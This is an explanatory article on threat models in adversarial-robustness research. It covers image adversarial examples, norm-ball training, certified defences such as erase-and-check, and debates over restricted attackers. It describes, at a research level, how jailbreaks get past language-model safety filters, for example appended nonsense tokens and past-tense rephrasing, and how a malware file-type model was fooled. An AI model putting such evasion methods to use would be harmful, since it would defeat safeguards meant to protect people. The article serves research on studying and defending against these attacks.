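# Restricted and Unrestricted Attackers in Research on AI Model Safety

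## What a threat model specifies and what restricting it means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working properly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in spam filters and image classifiers, and now study it in the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Every result depends on an assumption about the attacker. A restricted attacker may only submit inputs from a defined set, such as slightly altered copies of a given photograph. An unrestricted attacker may submit anything the system accepts. A model can handle slightly altered photographs well and still fail when someone uploads a different kind of picture.

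Much of the research assumes a restricted attacker because a computer can then find attacks and score defences without human help. Researchers disagree about whether studying restricted attackers is a sensible first problem or a distraction.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with each pixel value shifted by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the change made an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017).

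Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain how such a tiny change can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. If the attacker raises each pixel by $\epsilon$ when its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ when its weight is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have many pixels. Neural networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

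*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a text example in which a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant sentences to maths problems, which caused models trained to reason step by step to give wrong answers. According to the news site The Decoder, one such sentence said that cats sleep most of their lives, and error rates tripled. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a small model trained to write misleading hints for maths problems. Its hints also lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both much stronger than the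 small model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may do, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, nobody can properly test a claim of robustness. An attacker with no limits who wanted a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon could swap in a picture of a real gibbon or tamper with the model's weights, which would make "defeating" a defence trivial.

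A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any error or a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a virus scanner to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing when the scanner flags a harmless program by mistake.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can usually send inputs and see the outputs, but know little or nothing else. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is an old rule in cryptography, where designers publish their methods and keep only the key secret.

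Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a defender who moves after the attacker has settled on a method has a big advantage, because the defender can collect samples of the attacks and train on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and build an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Several methods for detecting adversarial examples seemed effective until someone attacked them this way. In real contests, such as the one over email spam, both sides keep adapting.

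A threat model also has to specify what counts as success for the attacker. Norm-ball research, described below, usually reports the share of test images on which an attack succeeds. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) use a much stricter standard, under which a single confident mistake breaks a defence. A model that resists 99% of attacks would fail by this standard, even though it would score very well in norm-ball research.

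These parts carry over to language models with some changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the possible inputs and outputs, the family of admissible attacks, and the attacker's goals and their consequences.

### Five rules for what an attacker may send

Most of the disagreement is about the remaining part, the permitted inputs. Gilmer and colleagues set out five possible rules for these inputs, and they wanted researchers who justify studying a rule on security grounds to give a realistic situation for it.

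Under the strictest rule, *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives an example they did not choose and may change it only in ways no human could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to work like this and found no compelling one, which became part of their criticism of the field. The nearest case may be a driver who wants traffic cameras to misread a number plate that still looks normal to a police officer, but even this driver has easier options, such as simulated mud.

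Under *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker still starts from a given example but may change it visibly, as long as the content stays intact. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match might try to evade an automatic copyright detector by cropping the video oddly or filming a television screen. Viewers know the stream is pirated and will tolerate these changes if they can still follow the fight.

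Under the *non-suspicious input* rule, the attacker doesn't have to begin with a given example and may send any input that a person would take for real. For example, a group of people might be banned from a building where cameras check faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. They could wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face, even if it doesn't resemble their own.

With *content-constrained input*, the attacker may send anything that carries a certain payload. For example, spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks like cropping and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

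The last case is *unconstrained input*, where the attacker may present any input. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera.

Chatbots mostly belong at this end. A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it has no natural limit. An image classifier's right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so image researchers had to require the attacker to stay close to an original picture. A chatbot should never produce dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original to stay close to.

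### The norm ball and adversarial training

The usual way to restrict an attacker on images is the norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed mathematical distance of a starting example. The attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change. $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the most damaging change of size at most $\epsilon$. The subscript $p$ determines how to measure size. With $p=\infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which is often set to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. With $p=0$, the attacker may change at most $\epsilon$ pixels, each by any amount.

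The restriction makes altered pictures easier to label. Asking people to label every picture is slow, but if $\epsilon$ is small, the altered panda is still a panda, so the computer can copy the label from the original. It can then generate attacks and score the results without human help. The search for attacks is only approximate, though, so a model may look robust because the search missed its weak points.

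Cheap attacks also make adversarial training possible, which means finding inputs on which a model fails, training on them, and repeating. In the norm-ball setting, the aim is to choose model weights $\theta$ that make the worst case as mild as possible, on average over the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on images of handwritten digits. Their attack fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time. After adversarial training, the error rate on examples made by the same method fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, so the improvement came from searching for damaging changes. When the adversarially trained network did fail, its average confidence in its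 wrong answers was still 81.4%.

### Why text has no agreed distance

None of this transfers neatly to language. Take the sentence "This medicine is safe for children" and compare it with these two:

- This medicine is not safe for children.
- Kids can take this drug without danger.

The Levenshtein distance, a common measure for text, counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Adding "not" reverses the meaning at a distance of only four characters, including the space, while the paraphrase keeps the meaning but is much farther from the original. A model trained to give the same answer to everything within four characters would therefore be learning to ignore the word "not".

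*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the Levenshtein distance between texts meets all the mathematical requirements for a distance. However, researchers have not agreed on a distance that tracks meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) calls defining a valid threat model for text "a great challenge" for this reason. It describes two usual workarounds, which limit the attacker to changing a few characters or a few tokens (words or pieces of words).

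It's unclear how reliably synonym swaps preserve a sentence's meaning, though they seem a safer limit on attackers. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) warns that a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, but cites earlier human evaluations in which the meaning mostly survived. Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether the changes made by two well-known synonym attacks preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 stood for "agree". The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below that mark. They plausibly explain the disagreement by noting that earlier studies often asked only whether two sentences were "similar", and people may call sentences similar when they differ by a couple of words, even if those words matter.

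Morris and colleagues propose four possible limits on text attacks. The altered text might have to preserve the original meaning, stay grammatical, overlap heavily with the original characters, or avoid looking suspicious to a reader. Which limits should apply depends on the situation, and the choice strongly affects the measured success rate. When the researchers tightened the meaning and grammar requirements on one of the synonym attacks without changing its search method, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

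### The subset argument

Most of the debate about restricted attackers relies on one piece of logic. Let $S$ be the inputs that the restricted attacker may send and $R$ the inputs that real attackers may send, and suppose that all of $S$ lies inside $R$. Then any input in $S$ that makes the model fail is also available to real attackers. But even a proof that no input in $S$ makes the model fail would prove nothing about the rest of $R$.

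Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, write the same relation in set notation, with small-change adversarial examples as a subset of all adversarial examples. They also showed that examples outside this subset can fool classifiers with strong defences against small changes. They used an image generator to make new pictures from scratch, had people confirm what the pictures showed, and reported success rates above 84% against these classifiers.

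Rando and colleagues accordingly call norm-ball robustness necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Carlini and colleagues are slightly more careful, writing that failure inside the norm ball "almost certainly" implies failure under realistic conditions. The hedge is reasonable because $S$ doesn't always lie inside $R$. A norm-ball attacker typically sets every pixel value directly and knows the model's weights. The thief holding a mask up to a stolen phone can do neither, and so may be unable to cause some of the failures a researcher finds. The claim that norm-ball robustness isn't sufficient is only about logical implication. Robustness to small changes might still carry over to other attacks in practice, but experiments would have to show this.

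### Other ways to make the problem tractable

Researchers can make the problem tractable by restricting the inputs, or they can leave the inputs free and simplify the task. In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, a model only has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when it is unsure, while attackers may submit any picture that human judges agree is clearly one or the other. A method that succeeded would work on every such picture, but it might not work on harder tasks. Researchers can also narrow what counts as a successful attack, for instance by counting only universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Attackers may then type anything, but a trick that works on only one request does not count as a success.

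The choice matters for misuse because people who want something dangerous from a model will send whatever works, including inputs that the researchers left out. It also matters for a model's own rare failures. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, and a deliberate search can find such a fault only among the inputs the searcher is allowed to try.

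## The case for studying restricted attackers first

People can support studying restricted attackers first without believing that real attackers follow the same rules. Researchers can define small changes to a photograph exactly and score them automatically, but they still can't build a classifier that withstands all of them. It seems sensible to solve this problem before moving on to a larger and vaguer one.

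### A toy problem with free labels

Starting with restricted attackers was roughly the original plan. According to a paper by Gilmer, Goodfellow and others, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

The scoring is easy because researchers can copy the label of an original picture to its altered versions, which is called *label propagation*. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an ordinary 8-bit image discards differences in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If two pictures differ by less than this at every pixel, a classifier should give them the same label, so nobody has to look at the second one to label it.

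Under this rule, one human label applies to a very large number of pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and airplanes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each number by up to 8 steps in either direction, each number can take up to 17 values. One picture labelled "cat" therefore provides the label for up to $17^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{3780}$. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures of this size, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that researchers have no good automatic way to test a model on the pictures this rule doesn't cover.

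Inherited labels can also be wrong. The point about cameras covers only changes smaller than one step, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is eight steps. At that size, an inherited label is right only if people still see the same object, which someone has to check. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a small test with human viewers, which suggests that people would agree with the inherited labels on only about 90% of attacked pictures, because some attacks change what a picture seems to show.

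Studying the toy problem had an early benefit unrelated to attackers. When Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on handwritten digits, the error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%, about as good as the best result then known for that version of the task. But on photographs, adversarial training now usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

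### Failing the easy case

By the subset argument, a model that fails on small changes isn't secure against real attackers who can make them, so researchers can use restricted attacks to reject bad defences. They can run these attacks automatically and drop any defence that fails, without paying anyone to invent cleverer attacks.

This is a good reason to use restricted attacks as a test, but a weaker reason to work on them first. A model that was robust to unrestricted attacks would also be robust to restricted ones, so researchers don't have to solve the restricted problem before starting on the unrestricted one. For example, a method that made a model see images as people do would also make it robust to changes people can't see. To justify the order of work, supporters also have to show that solving the restricted problem teaches researchers something about the unrestricted one.

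The argument also concerns only the model, while attackers usually face a whole product. Gilmer and colleagues mention the iPhone's face recognition, which uses a depth map as well as a picture, and suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. Such measures might protect a product even if its classifier does badly on norm-ball tests.

### Claims that others can refute

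Everyone who works on CIFAR-10 can use the same pictures and the same limit on the attacker, so outsiders can check a claimed defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a fixed set of four attacks on each model and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. Of the 98 defended models on its main CIFAR-10 list, four give the right answer on fewer than 2% of attacked pictures, which is hardly better than no defence. Two of those four come from papers accepted at major conferences. Another model scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it to second place.

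The size limit also helps researchers catch faulty tests. An attacker allowed to make larger changes should succeed at least as often as one limited to small changes, and an attacker allowed to replace the whole picture should always succeed. If a defence seems to do better against the more powerful attacker, the test has missed some attacks that work. Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion* and found worrying examples of it in published papers.

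Gilmer and colleagues are less impressed by the field's record of refuting defences, however. Finding the most damaging change inside a norm ball is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works on every network, so researchers must rely on approximate searches. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that turned out weaker than first reported, and they expect such cycles to continue. Exact rules didn't stop people from publishing bad defences, but they did let others show that the defences were bad, which is much harder when a claim is vague.

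### What a proof can cover

A proof, unlike even a good search, can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but only within a defined set of inputs. For images, such guarantees still come with low accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists three methods that give guarantees at the usual CIFAR-10 limit on how much an attacker can change a picture. Each guarantees the right answer on about 35% of pictures, and the resulting models get only about half of unattacked pictures right.

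In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) start with a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In the simplest case, the attacker tries to fool the filter by adding up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their simple method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method labels the prompt as harmful. One of the versions is the original request, so the method provably catches the attack whenever the filter flags that request on its own.

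Suppose that $d$ is 3, that each word is one token, and that the filter recognises "Help me forge a passport" as harmful. An attacker adds three nonsense words that fool it:

| Tokens erased | Text that the filter checks | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Help me forge a passport lamp seven blue | Safe |
| 1 | Help me forge a passport lamp seven | Safe |
| 2 | Help me forge a passport lamp | Safe |
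| 3 | Help me forge a passport | Harmful |

The attacker could have chosen any three words, because the last check would still have recovered the original request. Write $h(P)=1$ if the filter flags prompt $P$, and $EC(P)=1$ if erase-and-check does. For harmful prompts $P$ from a collection $\mathcal{H}$, and any added text $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[EC(P+\alpha)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[h(P)\right]$$

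Erase-and-check catches at least as many attacked prompts as the filter catches unattacked ones, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate their guarantee without running any attacks. The guaranteed detection rate was 92% on a set of 520 harmful prompts when the filter was the language model Llama 2. It was 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. When they attacked the DistilBERT filter without erase-and-check, adding 12 tokens was enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

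The saving over brute force is enormous. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from more than $10^{89}$ endings of 20 tokens, and erase-and-check covers them all with 21 runs of the filter. But the number of runs grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 30 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to six, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Runs of the filter |
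|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

With scattered tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for up to two added tokens to 28.11 seconds for up to six, even with the small filter. In the simplest case, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This caught over 90% of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each, but without a guarantee.

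Extra checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Erase-and-check could flag the harmless prompt "Tell me how not to start a fire" because erasing "not" makes it harmful. In the simplest case, with up to 20 tokens erased, it still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 did worse when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt.

Erase-and-check's guarantee has large gaps. It doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses on their own, as Llama 2 did 8% of the time. It also doesn't hold if the attacker adds more than $d$ tokens, and a long role-playing prompt can add hundreds. The largest gap is that the harmful request has to remain in the prompt word for word. If an attacker rephrases it, the method has nothing to erase, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Supporters are right that a proof needs a defined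 set of inputs, but this set includes nonsense endings and excludes ordinary rewording, which is much easier for a person to try.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

An ordinary classifier on RobustBench's list gets 94.78% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures right and 0% of attacked ones. The best models have improved a lot on this, but not recently:

| Year of publication | Right answers on attacked pictures |
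|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still showed the 2024 model in first place, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no models from after 2024 on the list. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

The best model still fails on about 26% of attacked pictures. If people agree with only about 90% of the inherited labels, a model that saw exactly as people do would gain about 16 points, not 26. The attackers know the model's weights and can set every pixel, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a stranger with a camera could fool the model. Fixing these failures wouldn't make the model secure, because defences against small changes often fail against other attacks.

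The remaining gap does show that the supposedly easy problem was harder than it seemed. In 2017, OpenAI recommended adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. If the plan was to solve the toy problem and then move on, the field is still on the first step. A supporter can reply that a problem this persistent must reflect something important about how these models work. That's possible, but a problem can also persist without teaching researchers much, and they can't tell from the scores which is true here.

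### Basic research and real threats

Gilmer and colleagues mostly criticise the norm ball, but Goodfellow, a co-author, used the paper to record two disagreements with the other authors. They argue that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures should be assumed to make a system less secure, since an attacker can send ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow replies that security usually depends less on the number of possible errors than on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it on other models. The method from the 2014 paper computes only one altered version of each picture, a tiny share of all possible pictures, yet that version fools most undefended models. Removing such a predictable error could justify some extra mistakes elsewhere.

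Goodfellow's advice is to weigh the two kinds of mistakes by how often attackers are likely to appear. Suppose that a share $p$ of all pictures come from norm-ball attackers. An ordinary model gets a share $a$ of normal pictures right and no attacked ones, while a robust model gets $c$ of the normal pictures and $r$ of the attacked ones right. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

$$p > \frac{a-c}{(a-c)+r}$$

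The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.50% of normal images correctly. The best robust model classifies 93.68% of normal images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. If the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image, the robust model is the better choice once attackers send more than about 7.3% of the images. An app that identifies garden birds will probably never receive that large a share of attacked images, but a filter for banned images might. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball, which favors the robust model.

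Goodfellow also disagrees about the purpose of the research. Work on small changes can count as basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and it may help with realistic threats later.

Catherine Olsson makes a similar point in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Olsson says that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat, but that journalists and policymakers often miss it. It's fair to ask who would carry out the attack if a paper claims to make a product safer, but the question is mostly irrelevant if the paper tries to explain why a model labels an image a gibbon when people see a panda.

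This answers a good part of the criticism from Gilmer and colleagues, who suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. But it doesn't excuse the papers they quote that called small changes a "major security concern". Experts may know the difference, but they haven't always made it clear in their writing.

Olsson also notes that the "adversary" doesn't have to be a person. A company might test thousands of inputs, keep the ones that earn the most clicks, and unintentionally select ones that exploit a model's mistakes. This is a good reason to care about worst cases, but not a reason to study the norm ball in particular, because the company's inputs don't have to be close to a starting example.

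### Image robustness as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort makes a more ambitious argument in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024). People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so engineers train a model on many labelled pictures and hope that it learns the same rule. The trained model agrees with people on almost all pictures, even those covered in random noise. But a deliberate search can find a tiny change to the picture that makes the model label the tortoise a tank.

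Fort thinks that alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want, has the same form as the image problem. People can't fully write down their values either, so engineers have to convey them indirectly. A model could agree with people in every ordinary test and still disagree disastrously in rare cases that only a search would find. Images are the easier case because the task is narrower and has good benchmarks. Fort argues that if researchers can't solve the problem for images, that is a bad sign for alignment.

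Fort also doubts that scale and adversarial training will be enough, because retraining on one failure after another can't cover such a large space. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) partly supports this. It reports that in vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, the gains in robustness from more data level off logarithmically.

One weakness of the analogy is that a model with a good norm-ball score may not see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the most robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with human judgements. The models agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. The maximum possible was about 86% to 88%, because people also disagree with one another. The more robust models didn't seem to agree with people more often. This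 is compatible with Fort's goal of human-like vision, but it suggests that norm-ball scores are a poor measure of progress towards it. Another weakness is that people often disagree about values, more than they do about whether something is a tortoise.

Fort quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere. That is a little harsh, given the scores on CIFAR-10. Fort takes the remark as a reason to put serious effort into images. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini instead presented the field's history as a warning about what could happen to them if they followed the same path.

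### Simpler goals for language models

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) worry that jailbreak research will repeat the mistakes of image research with less chance of catching them. Jailbreak research has no benchmark as simple as the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Outsiders broke more than 50 published defences for earlier kinds of models, but Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such checks on language models, which cost much more to run and take a lot of manual work to attack. Researchers also can't rely on the test that an attack without limits should always succeed. When the paper was written, automatic attacks often failed even against undefended language models, so a bad defence could survive them.

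The scores are also hard to interpret. In a typical test, researchers collect harmful requests, search for prompts that make the model comply, and use another language model to judge whether the answers are harmful. Changing the judge can change the score. Some benchmarks also count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even for models that were never trained to refuse it, so a bad score may reflect the developer's policy rather than a successful attack.

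Schwinn and colleagues suggest that some studies should use narrow goals that a simple program can check. For example, an attacker might try to make a model use slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. Another option is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden input. The designers know that at least one prompt works, so if an attack finds none, they can blame a weak attack rather than a secure model. Schwinn and colleagues also call for shared leaderboards and more work on open models. They recommend all of this alongside realistic testing.

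The proposal has much in common with the toy problem of 2014, but it simplifies only the goal and still lets the attacker type anything. This somewhat weakens the case for starting with restricted attackers, because clear scoring is one of the main reasons to study them, and these tests would provide it without limiting the inputs.

Searching for a hidden key may be a poor substitute for searching for jailbreaks. There may be only one input that reveals the key, while a harmful request can have countless jailbreaks, so an algorithm that is good at one task might be bad at the other. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests in general could drift away from real attacks and give people a false sense of security. They mention that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or just asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most of the leading models of the time. People discovered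 these tricks, which the automatic attacks had missed.

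## The case that restricted attackers misdirect research

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the norm ball has led researchers to defend against an attacker who may not exist. In 2018 they counted well over fifty papers that used roughly the norm-ball rules. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that had used the rules to protect a real system. They also argue that some of the defences make a system easier to attack.

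The rules may have become so popular because they are convenient. As the forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?* speculates, researchers can write a small change as one short equation and study it without learning anything about the field where someone will use the model.

### Stop signs and malware

The most common example in these papers is an attacker who makes small changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. But an attacker who wants a crash has no reason to keep the changes small. They could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and false signs anyway.

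Later tests on real cars mostly support this criticism. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system on the road, so such attacks are possible. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published methods for hiding signs from four popular car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

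One likely reason is that once the camera has recognised a sign, the car keeps it in memory until it has driven past. An attack therefore has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign. Suppose the camera has 20 independent chances to recognise the sign, and the attack defeats each one with a probability of 95%. The sign then stays hidden on only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of approaches, so knocking it down works much better.

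Malware is a more realistic case, because malware authors do try to fool detectors. Gilmer and colleagues found two papers on defending malware detectors against small changes to the list of features they extract from a program. Gilmer and colleagues think it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes, since sophisticated ones already encrypt their code so that each copy looks different.

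The best counterexample is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. The researchers fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing just 13 bytes of a malicious file, so the file went to the wrong scanner. This was much easier than fooling the right scanner. They had Gmail's permission, and Google has since deployed a defence against which even a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

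This shows that methods from research on small changes can break a real product, but not that real attackers have to keep their changes small. Nasr and colleagues say that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as good for the attacker if the malware still runs. They count bytes because the count roughly measures how hard the attack is and helps them compare defences. That seems like a sensible use of a restricted attacker, as long as nobody assumes real attackers will keep to the limit.

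Gilmer and colleagues find similar problems with other popular examples. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would rather have a good mask, which might also fool the guard, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. An altered cheque might trick a machine into reading a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the picture will see the mismatch and reverse the payment.

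### What attackers have done so far

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the study of phishing pages that NIST describes. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small changes to an input would raise the model's loss fastest, and most attacks in the research literature rely on gradients. The phishers seem not to have used them. Besides the cropping and blurring described earlier, Apruzzese and colleagues found that 25 of the 100 pages altered the style of the company's name and 13 left out the logo.

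The researchers can't prove that none of the phishers used gradients. Their sample also came from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to get past network intrusion detectors.

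Attackers may avoid gradient attacks only because easier methods still work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got through. If companies block the easier methods, attackers may turn to gradient attacks. That is a reason for some people to study them early, but it hardly justifies how the field divides its effort. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from the top four security conferences of 2019 to 2021, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are already active.

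### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking, for any set of rules, whether the attacker could win without modifying any inputs. In a *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, did roughly this. They posted pictures on Twitter of things the app had misclassified, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. Most of them presumably knew nothing about machine learning.

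If a model gets a share $r$ of ordinary inputs wrong, the attacker needs $1/r$ attempts on average to find a mistake. Adversarial training usually increases $r$ on photographs, which makes the model easier for this attacker to beat. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 0.50% of normal images wrong, so the attacker needs about 200 attempts. The best robust model gets 6.32% wrong, so the attacker needs about 16, less than a tenth as many.

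The attacker can then submit the same mistake again and again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates the share of $m$ attempts that succeed:

$$\tilde r = \frac{m-\frac{1}{r}}{m}$$

If a model has an error rate of 2%, an attacker with 10,000 attempts spends about 50 finding a mistake and succeeds with the other 9,950, a success rate of about 99.5%. The same formula gives 98.0% for the ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison and 99.8% for the robust one. The robust model is still worse, but the difference no longer matters much. To keep the attacker's success rate to 5%, a model could make only about one mistake in 9,500 ordinary images.

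Gilmer and colleagues are right that extra mistakes help an attacker who chooses the starting image, but making fewer mistakes is a weak defence if the attacker can freely repeat those that remain. Norm-ball scores don't reveal either problem because they average over random starting images.

### Breaking a defence by changing the rules

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best norm-ball defence for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had used adversarial training against attackers who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many researchers had tried to break it within this limit, and none had succeeded.

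Gilmer and colleagues dropped the size limit and required only that a person could still clearly read the original digit. In one attack, they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The defence was 0% robust to this attack. In another, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This attack didn't use the model's weights or training data, and it needed a median of six queries to find a mistake.

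A defence against small changes should be expected to fail against large ones, and Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised that it did. A larger norm ball wouldn't help, because the background changes were so big that a norm ball of that size around a "3" would also contain pictures of other digits. A model trained to answer "3" everywhere inside it would have to get those other digits wrong.

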